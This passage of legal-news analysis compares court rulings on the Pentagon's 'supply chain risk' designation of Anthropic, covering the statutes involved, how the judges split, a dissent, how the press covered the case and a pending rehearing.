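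According to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the court's free speech ruling was that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, "Not Its Speech". If that is right, Trump's "woke" post doesn't make the designation illegal, because an official can despise a company's politics and still have a lawful reason to stop using its product.

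The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin could not see how an American company became one by arguing about a contract. The 2018 law refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The judges also differed over how far to trust the Pentagon. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might tamper with Claude and found none. Katsas deferred more to Hegseth's judgment about a risk that might never materialise.

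The more cautious approach has some merit, since a military can't wait for a supplier to sabotage it before acting. But nearly any software company could tamper with its next product. If that possibility is enough to justify exclusion, the government could exclude almost any supplier it has fallen out with, and courts would have little to check.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence for the Pentagon's finding, AP (2026) reported. Clearinghouse describes her dissent as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", because otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on that point.

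News reports sometimes oversimplified the outcome. TechRadar wrote at the start of September that the designation "was recently overturned", but only one of the two designations had been. After the appeals ruling, Eastman (2026) wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Lin would have agreed with that, but she objected to branding the company a potential saboteur and trying to cut it off from everyone else.

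Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes. The Pentagon cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers, and Trump's "woke company" post no longer keeps Claude out of civilian agencies. These limits matter financially to Anthropic, which had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

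On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so a second appeals court may still have to decide whether Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic for its contract terms or for its opinions.
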